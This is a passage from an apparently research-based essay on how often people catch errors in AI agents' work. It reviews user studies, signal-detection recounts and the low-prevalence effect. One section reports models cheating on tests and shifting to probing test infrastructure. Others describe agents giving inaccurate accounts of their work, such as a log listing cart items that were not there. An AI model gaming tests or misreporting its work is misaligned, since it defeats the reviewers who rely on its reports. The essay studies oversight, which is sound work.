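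However, errors may not become rarer as fast as models improve, because people also give them harder work. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October, so the rise in success rates does not measure the agents' improvement alone. If users keep moving to tasks at the limit of what agents can do, errors will remain common in those tasks. The low-prevalence problem would then be worst for routine tasks, which agents almost always get right.

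Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct or because they had stopped noticing problems. The doubled success rate makes the first explanation more likely, at least for that group.

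### How people review agents at work

Passi and Singh distinguish between auditing an agent's finished work, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand. The choice of practice affects what a reviewer can see and how rare the errors are.

Auditing takes place after the agent has finished, so the reviewer faces the higher error rate of whole tasks. It can also require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. The biology laboratory mainly audits, examining outputs and logs after each run. But its staff are testing the agents, so they expect failures and have time to look for them, which may not be true of an office worker with a deadline.

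In monitoring, the reviewer tries to catch a problem while there is still time to stop it. One biologist in the laboratory plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, and if they don't, the analysis has already gone wrong. This quick check helps catch errors that somebody has anticipated, but it would not expose labels that are off by one frame, because the graph would look almost the same.

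Users of Claude Code tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, not as neglect. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that users catch a larger share of errors, because an agent that runs without approvals also gives them more to interrupt.

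People also watch agents less closely on complex tasks. On Anthropic's public developer platform, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Long tasks have more steps to approve and more steps that can go wrong.

Steering happens before the agent starts, when the user might revise its plan, restrict the files it can open or specify the method it should use. This can change how often errors occur. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden methods and threatened to fail them, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the 22 models cheated more. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A reviewer who had learned to look for copied solutions would then have fewer cases of cheating to find, and some would be of a less familiar kind.

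## What have studies of people checking agents found?

In experiments, people checking the work of AI agents catch about half of the errors or fewer, and they are often confident in their judgment when they miss one. The experiments are small. In most of them, at least a fifth of the items contained an error, so people might catch an even smaller share where errors are rare.

### Judging finished answers

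Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked alongside the agent and could correct it as it worked. Besides the aquarium task, they had it collect recipes and put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart. Five of the ten completed recipe attempts ended in a wrong result, as did one of the nine completed pizza attempts. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

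Another participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway, as a reviewer with a high criterion might. The first study gives no overall hit rate because the researchers counted the tasks that ended with errors but not the errors that people fixed along the way.

In the second study, people judged tasks the agent had already finished. Each answer came with one of three types of summary of the trace. The "flowchart" showed the agent's main steps in order. The "citation" was a short text with links to screenshots. The "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent seemed to have met. People could also see the full trace. Each person judged three answers with each type of summary, and two of the three were wrong.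 They could respond "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm".

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Across all three summaries, people correctly judged about 52% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. The 52% is only roughly a hit rate, because for some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response, and a person who cannot confirm an answer has not necessarily found an error in it. The comparison between summaries is also weak, because each summary had its own tasks. The specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

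Many of the people who accepted wrong answers had found the agent's process reasonable. But a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out properly, and a summary of the plan leaves out the places where the agent might have made mistakes.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the original trace and compared this new interface with the old one. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. The agent had made these errors itself while running on OpenAI's GPT-5, but the researchers chose which runs to show. People could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task. They answered "yes" or "no" to whether the result was correct, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues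 concluded that the new interface made no meaningful difference.

### A recount of the third study

Accuracy combines hits and correct rejections, but the published averages are detailed enough to separate them. Twelve people judged four answers each, which gives 48 judgements per interface, 24 on wrong answers and 24 on right ones. The accuracies of 72.92% and 77.08% therefore correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements.

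With the new interface, nobody rejected a right answer, so the 37 correct judgements must consist of 24 acceptances of right answers and 13 hits. With the old interface, some people rejected right answers, and their confidence ratings for those rejections had an average of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, would produce exactly these figures. Two false alarms would leave 22 acceptances of right answers, and so 13 hits again.

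| Interface | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 13 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| New | 13 | 11 | 0 | 24 |

These counts are inferred, but they also reproduce the other published averages, including the times. For example, people using the old interface had an average confidence of 3.54 on hits, 3.64 on misses, 1.50 on false alarms and 5.05 on correct rejections. Weighting these by the counts gives 4.17, the published average confidence for that interface.

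The hit rate was therefore 54% with both interfaces. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two false alarms by people who had almost no confidence in their answers.

For the old interface, z(0.542) = 0.10 and z(0.083) = −1.38, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.6. People leaned towards accepting answers even though half of them were wrong. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 77% of the wrong answers and rejected about 23% of the right ones.

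The new interface had no false alarms, so its d′ needs a correction. A standard correction adds half a case to each of the four counts, which gives a d′ of 1.4 for the old interface and 2.2 for the new one. This apparently large gain in sensitivity depends on the same two judgements. The hit rate is uncertain too. Even if all 24 judgements were independent, 13 hits would be compatible with a true hit rate of about 35% to 72%.

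Speed and confidence did change. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (effect size g = 0.85, confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). The ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers had added them by hand, following the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met got a green tick.

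### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed the automated checks on another, and passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect on the third. Participants had to run the checks before handing in their work, and the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. The first attempt was therefore faulty on four of the six tasks, and on two of the four where it passed the checks.

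People found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied from one in 12 to nine in 12 depending on the defect. In the easiest case, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In the hardest, it had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable but also merged back-to-back classes, because it had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

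Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each person got with each silent defect:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested something relevant to the task but unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
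| Repaired the defect | 28 |

If recognising a defect counts as a hit, the hit rate is about 45%, somewhat higher than the repair rate. In the refund task, testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the fault at once, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it, however often people did so.

In terms of the two thresholds from visual search, most of these misses look like early quitting. In 34 of the 43 unrepaired cases, people stopped before they had any evidence that could reveal the defect. In only five cases, they had the evidence but did not see what it meant. Some people may have stopped because they did not know what else to test, however. The six beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, the 23 people with intermediate skills 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. These groups are small, though a link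 between skill and detection is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 for the timetable defect, which 11 of 12 people failed to repair, and 4.50 for the refund defect.

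Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. They also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that extra time would have gone into the repair. Visible activity was a less useful sign. People spent 62% of the time without typing in successful tasks and 43% in failed ones, probably because reading and thinking involve no typing. Heart rate did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

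A third of the tasks started with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell how often people tried to fix code that had no errors.

### After a failure and after a success

In the coding study, whether people repaired a silent defect also seemed to depend on the task just before it. When the defect came directly after a visible failure, people repaired 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they repaired only one of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success can be enough to undo this. If so, a reviewer whose agent is usually right would be less alert most of the time.

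The second figure, 9%, comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.046) in a test that allowed for several tasks coming from the same person. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure repaired it in 39% of cases, so the 9% is unusually low, and there is little sign that a failure raised detection much above its usual level. The published totals also imply one more repair after a failure than the two groups add up to. If that repair belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double to 18%.

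In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, people described something similar. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once they knew it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts fit the idea that the quitting threshold moves with experience, but people's memories of their own inattention are weak evidence for it.

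Learning about missed errors may also have helped. After the first round, the researchers showed people the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Almost everyone did more than the compulsory checks in both rounds, so the improvement came from choosing better checks and interpreting the results better. One participant had felt good about all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and suspected "a trap in the questions" from then on.

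Practice could explain part of this improvement, because no comparison group went without the results. People also learned from the results that hidden defects were common, as they were in this experiment. Their confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they became better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

### When every item is wrong

Two experiments contained no correct items, so neither could measure false alarms. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others by watching a recording. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.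 Every task contained a dark pattern, and nobody told the participants that the study was about dark patterns.

Tang and colleagues measured how often people avoided manipulation by 16 kinds of dark pattern. The average rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent. The supervisors' rate was higher on ten kinds, the same on four and lower on two. Tang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which counts the four ties as improvements. The rate for each kind comes from about 11 people, so many of the differences on individual kinds could be due to chance.

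The 85% is not a hit rate. Some of it is due to Operator, which had avoided more dark patterns than the other agents in an earlier test. People also tended to stop a task whenever Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this protected them from manipulations they had not noticed. They reported seeing no manipulative design in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

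The interviews show that several people attended only to the product Operator had picked and ignored the rest of the page. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and said they would not have chosen those. A trace can narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, because it shows what the agent looked at, while some errors are failures to consider something. A participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly complained that they could check single facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

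The second experiment is far larger, but each person judged only one item. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for half the teachers and 2 for the rest. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggestion appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

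A teacher who left an unfairly harsh 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers were 1.39 points off when the harsh mark seemed to come from a colleague and 1.59 points off when it seemed to come from an AI. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The apparent source made no significant difference for unfairly generous marks. Teachers who thought the AI was more capable were more willing to leave its harsh marks unchanged.

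The exercise and the list of right answers were the same whatever the label, so the label probably affected how readily teachers overruled the suggestion. They may also have read the list less carefully when they trusted the source. The experiment included no fair suggestions, so we cannot tell whether teachers were too reluctant to change marks labelled as AI or less inclined to change marks in general.

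### Checks of other AI output

The fullest figures come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI judge that scores teaching videos using three cooperating language-model agents. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that any errors had been planted.

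The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 scores that the AI had got right, so about a quarter of the items were wrong. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. Dong and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 in the equal-variance model, close to the first estimate.

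Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Caught | d′, with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

A study's hit rate therefore depends partly on how large its planted errors are. With the same experts and videos, Dong and colleagues could have reported a hit rate of 29% or 55% if they had planted errors of only one size.

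The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This difference resembles the Greek teachers' reluctance to correct harsh marks from an AI, but it is based on only nine items scored too generously and 17 scored too harshly.

These experts had an advantage over most reviewers because they had already scored each video themselves. But the scores they were judged against were debatable. A single researcher settled them after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts' first ratings agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the "misses" may be honest differences of opinion. The experts lacked the knowledge to catch other errors. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it.

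After seeing a planted error, the experts changed their own score only 21% of the time. Keeping the score may have been the right response, because an expert whose first score was sound had no reason to change it. In an office, however, a reviewer who noticed an error and ignored it would be failing at oversight.

Physicians did worse with a more familiar kind of text. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which (22%) contained a serious error. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians objected. Between 35%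 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, and one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The low-prevalence effect would predict this, but the experiment had no version with more faulty drafts, so it cannot show that the share of errors was the cause. A false alarm is also hard to define in this task, because a physician may edit a sound draft just to change its tone. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors, whereas the AI reviewers in Fox and Markham's experiments were much worse at catching omissions.

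*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a rare error that nobody planted. Six physicians used AI drafts to write discharge notes for emergency patients. An audit of 50 drafts found invented details in only one, which listed a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the least experienced did not. A hit rate of five in six would be impressive at 2% prevalence, but it comes from a single error, and a physician may easily notice a splint that was never there. The audit also found six omissions, which the researchers thought unimportant because physicians who wrote their notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

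### The studies side by side

Only the third study of Magentic-UI and the study of teaching videos give reasonably clean figures for both hits and false alarms. The criterion was positive in both, at about 0.6 and 0.7, which means that reviewers leaned towards answering "fine". That is reasonable when a quarter of the items are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. It is harder to justify when half of the items are wrong, unless the reviewers believed that errors were rarer than that.

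Little is known about what participants believed about the AI. Some researchers warned them that it could be wrong, while others hid the purpose of the study. A warning seems to make some difference. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with the help of an AI that sometimes gave bad advice. Afterwards, 93% of warned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 20%). The first two percentages count people who reported noticing any error, so they do not show how many more errors the warned group caught.

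When researchers ask people eight times in an hour whether a result is correct, those people have good reason to suspect that some results are wrong, even without a warning. A busy employee who gets a finished report from an agent has no such hint.

The hit rates in the table are not directly comparable because the tasks and the sizes of the errors differ so much, so differences between rows are weak evidence about the effect of prevalence. A dash means that the published accounts don't give the information.

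| Study | Task | People | Items with an error | Hits | False alarms | Feedback | Told to expect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Judge a web agent's answers | 12 | 67% | About 52% | About 8% | — | Asked whether each answer was correct |
| Third study, old interface | Judge a web agent's answers | 12 | 50% | 54% (inferred) | 8% (inferred) | — | Asked whether each answer was correct |
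| Third study, new interface | Judge a web agent's answers | 12 | 50% | 54% (inferred) | 0% (inferred) | — | Asked whether each answer was correct |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Accept or repair a coding agent's work | 36 | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects repaired | — | Results after each round | Told that passing the checks was no guarantee |
| Tang and colleagues | Supervise a web agent on manipulative pages | 22 | 100% | 85% avoided, not all noticed | Not measurable | — | No |
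| Dong and colleagues | Check an AI's scores for teaching videos | 12 | About 25% | 44% | 10% | — | Told that the AI could be wrong |
| Biro and colleagues | Edit AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 | 22% | About 33% | — | — | — |
| Goulas and colleagues | Revise a suggested mark | 1,339 | 100% | Harsh marks left 1.4 to 1.6 points off | Not measurable | None possible, one item each | — |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | Edit AI-drafted discharge notes | 6 | 2% with an invention | 5 of 6, on one error | — | — | — |

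## Do studies with frequent errors overstate detection?

Studies with frequent errors probably overstate detection, at least for errors that reviewers expect to be rare, but nobody knows by how much. No published experiment appears to have varied how often an AI agent makes mistakes and then measured how many of those mistakes people caught. The argument depends on combining studies of oversight with research on visual search. A few experiments with AI suggestions, automation and phishing emails test parts of this argument.

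### The argument

In steps, the argument is:

1. In most studies of people checking AI, a third or more of the items contain an error.
2. In ordinary work, errors are rarer than that.
3. When targets become rarer, people raise their criterion, while their sensitivity stays about the same.
4. People at work therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the studies report.

Errors were frequent in most of the studies compared above, with at least half of the items faulty, though in a few the share was a quarter or less. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged testimonies with the help of an AI assessment that was wrong in one trial out of three. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes much of the empirical research on oversight as controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

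How often errors occur at work depends on the task. An employee who delegates long, difficult tasks may see faulty results about as often as study participants do. The argument that studies overstate detection applies better to routine tasks, single actions that need approval, and serious mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

The claim that rarity leaves sensitivity unchanged comes almost entirely from visual search, and even there it holds only on average. In other tasks, rarity might also make people worse at recognising a target. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that people became more sensitive to phishing emails when they encountered them more often during training. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, excessive reliance on automated advice depends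 on attention as well as on decision bias. A person who pays less attention gathers less evidence, which lowers d′. If rare errors also reduce sensitivity, hit rates at work would be even lower than a change of criterion alone implies.

The conclusion also requires reviewers to believe that errors are rare, and many people don't. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), about 20% of respondents thought generative AI never or rarely makes mistakes, while 70% thought it does so sometimes, often or very often. Users and non-users gave similar answers. But "sometimes" could mean 5% of the time or 30%, and people may expect fewer errors from a particular agent that has worked well for them for months.

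### Are planted errors easier to find?

Studies could also overstate detection because the errors that researchers plant, however rare, may be easier to find than the ones AI systems make.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares how well automatic checks catch planted errors and errors the model made itself. The system it tests turns plain-language questions into database queries and uses a confidence score to decide whether to show or withhold each answer. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled correct, 60 of each kind. Four of the checks, which followed fixed rules, stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted. Checks that used a language model as judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself.

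The gap is even larger after allowing for false alarms. Filtering by the score also withheld between a third and two fifths of the answers the researchers had left unchanged. If those answers are typical of correct ones, d′ for the model's own errors was only about 0.1 to 0.3, which means the score barely distinguished them from correct answers. For the planted errors that a language model judged, d′ was roughly 0.8 to 1.7.

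These figures describe software, and people may respond differently, but the type of planted error matters for any checker. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, some briefs contained a figure copied from another company, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer corrected 89% of these errors when it had to make between one and nine lookups, compared with 44% to 67% for other types. Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

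The third Magentic-UI study avoids most of this problem because the agent made the errors itself, so it is the best available starting point for estimating the effect of rarity alone.

### How far the hit rate might fall

With the old interface, people in that study caught 54% of the wrong answers and rejected 8% of the right ones, according to the recount above. The unrounded rates give a d′ of 1.49 and a c of 0.64. Since z(H) = d′/2 − c, z(H) starts at 0.10. If c rises by 0.5 and d′ stays the same, z(H) falls to −0.40, a hit rate of 35%. If c rises by 1.0 instead, z(H) falls to −0.90, a hit rate of 19%.

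The experiments on rarity suggest which values are realistic:

| Rise in c | Where researchers observed a rise of about this size | Projected H | Projected F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 54% | 8% |
| 0.13 | Road hazards, 50% to 4% prevalence, no feedback | 49% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | Tools and letters, 50% to 10% prevalence | 35% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | Road hazards, 50% to 4% prevalence, full feedback | 26% | 1.6% |
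| 1.0 | Tools, 50% to 1% prevalence | 19% | 0.9% |

The values for tools are based on the assumption that sensitivity did not change. A rise of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for an agent that gets one task in ten wrong, and 1.0 for one that gets one in a hundred wrong, provided reviewers have learned how reliable the agent is.

The starting hit rate is also uncertain. The data are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. Across that range, the projected hit rate is 19% to 53% for a rise of 0.5 and 8% to 34% for a rise of 1.0.

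A higher criterion also reduces false alarms. In 1,000 tasks with ten errors, reviewers who kept the rates from the study would catch about five errors and raise about 82 false alarms. If their criterion were 1.0 higher, they would catch about two errors and raise eight or nine false alarms. An employer who cares more about wasted time than about missed errors might prefer the higher criterion.

People reviewing agents might shift their criterion further than people searching for tools or letters, because the ideal shift is larger when the evidence is weaker, and d′ was lower in the Magentic-UI study than in those searches. For someone with a d′ of 1.49 who wants to maximise accuracy, the best criterion rises by 1.48 when prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. People searching for tools and letters made a little over half to about two thirds of the ideal shift. If reviewers of agents made the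 same proportion of it, their criterion would rise by 0.8 to 1.0 at 10% prevalence, and they would catch only 19% to 24% of the errors.

The radiologists' results suggest a smaller shift. Their sensitivity was similar to that of the Magentic-UI participants, but their criterion was only 0.44 higher in the clinic, where prevalence was about 1%, than in the laboratory, where it was 50%. The same rise would lower the Magentic-UI participants' hit rate to about 37%. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) gives many other examples of people adjusting too little to base rates and payoffs, including quality inspectors and people reading dental images. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", and it also occurs when people have an automatic aid, such as a red or green light that indicates whether to stop production.

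The Magentic-UI participants were already reluctant to call an answer wrong, so their criterion could have less room to rise. Their criterion of 0.64 would maximise accuracy if about 28% of the answers were wrong, so perhaps they had assumed an error rate near that. But people who searched for tools and letters also started out reluctant to report a target, and their criteria still rose when targets became rare.

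### Experiments with AI suggestions

Lijo's experiment comes closest to a direct test. A language model reviewing for errors checked less and missed more of them when its prompt understated the error rate. But the experiment didn't test human reviewers, and it changed only the stated error rate, not the true one.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggested value, and participants judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven tables were the same for everyone, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

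The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. People who started with three errors flagged slightly more of the correct values, but the difference may be due to chance. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm beliefs about AI or assessed each suggestion afresh.

This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but we can infer little from it about rare errors. Across all ten tables, 40% of the suggestions were wrong in one group and 70% in the other, so errors were common in both. Three suggestions are also too few to learn an error rate well, especially since people apparently received no feedback and would have had to spot the early errors themselves.

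In the same experiment, people with negative attitudes towards AI caught more of the wrong values but also rejected more of the right ones, as people with a lower criterion would. They were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues recommend measuring such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and readiness to object improves accuracy when most items are faulty. If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, the extra false alarms could easily make these people less accurate than those with positive attitudes.

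In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate more directly. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Participants guessed each result before seeing it, and saw a summary at the end. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram.

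The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Under the bidding rules, the best bid is the chance of success multiplied by $0.50. If people had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, they should have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between one error and five, the actual bids fell by $0.06, while these ideal bids fell by $0.20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their ability, but the small response is consistent with sluggish adjustment.

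The experiment shows that people notice the difference between 10% and 50% errors and change their behaviour somewhat. But it measured willingness to use the tool, and nobody had to find a hidden mistake. People who trust a tool more might check its work less, but the bids don't measure checking.

### Experiments with automation that rarely fails

Researchers who study aircraft cockpits have asked a similar question for decades. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment in which people monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. The researchers called this "complacency". When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

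An employee who checks an agent's output between meetings and emails is more like the participants who had several tasks, whereas participants in most oversight studies only check output. This is a reason to expect lower hit rates at work than in those studies. But the experiment compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rare failures. The result for people who only monitored also suggests that an automated system's record doesn't always affect detection.

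*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested people with only one failure in a 30-minute session. People were more likely to miss it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, whether they did a simple monitoring task alone or a complex one alongside other tasks. People who did only the complex monitoring task missed it equally often in both periods. Since the failure was equally rare for everyone, the difference between early and late failures reflects the vigilance decrement, not prevalence.

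### Rare phishing emails

Checking emails for phishing is closer to reviewing an agent's work than searching a picture is, because the person reads text, the warning signs vary, and a fake can look almost the same as a real message. The evidence from phishing detection conflicts.

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automatic filters that remove most attacks make people more likely to fall for the rest. Similarly, an agent that corrects more of its own mistakes could make its reviewers more likely to miss the ones that remain.

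However, the study had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each person in the 1% group received three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks comes from 11 people, who received 33 attacks in total.

In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with a larger set of real emails. Phishing emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each group saw. Wei found no significant difference between the groups in misses, sensitivity or criterion. This doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because a hit rate based on so few attacks per person is very imprecise. But it does mean the low-prevalence effect is much less certain for phishing emails than for visual search.

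Most phishing studies can't help settle the question because they have the same weakness as the studies of agent oversight. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails and lists this as a limitation, explaining that a realistic proportion of phishing emails would require people to assess many more emails.

### Agent errors are varied and hard to anticipate

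Experiments with a single kind of target may not apply to the review of AI agents, because a reviewer may not know what kind of error to look for. An airport screener knows what a gun looks like, but an agent may have misread a date, used an unofficial website or left out a requirement.

Variety among errors is unlikely to protect reviewers from the low-prevalence effect, though. In the luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players did worst on the rarest kinds. Reviewers' expectations should also matter more when the evidence is weak, as it often is for an unfamiliar error.

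The objection is stronger for errors that people would miss at any prevalence. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who failed to repair a silent defect had stopped before they had any evidence of it. Rarer defects would probably make people stop even earlier if they had stopped because they thought further checks weren't worth the effort, but might make little difference if they had run out of ideas. The published results don't show how many people stopped for each reason.

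### Review takes minutes of reasoning

In the visual search experiments, people usually decide within a few seconds. A reviewer who spends ten minutes comparing an agent's answer with its sources might depend less on expectations.

Slow, careful reading does not guarantee detection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, handled badly. Those without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo notes that the difference could be due to too much trust in the model or to low stakes, and that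 the published data aren't enough to tell which.

Neither study compared rare errors with common ones, so neither shows a low-prevalence effect in slow work. But reviewers can save more time by stopping early when the work is slow. Halving a three-second look at a picture saves only 1.5 seconds. In Lijo's model of checking, the best checking time falls from about 20 minutes to 4 minutes when the share of faulty drafts falls from 50% to 2%.

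### Feedback is often missing

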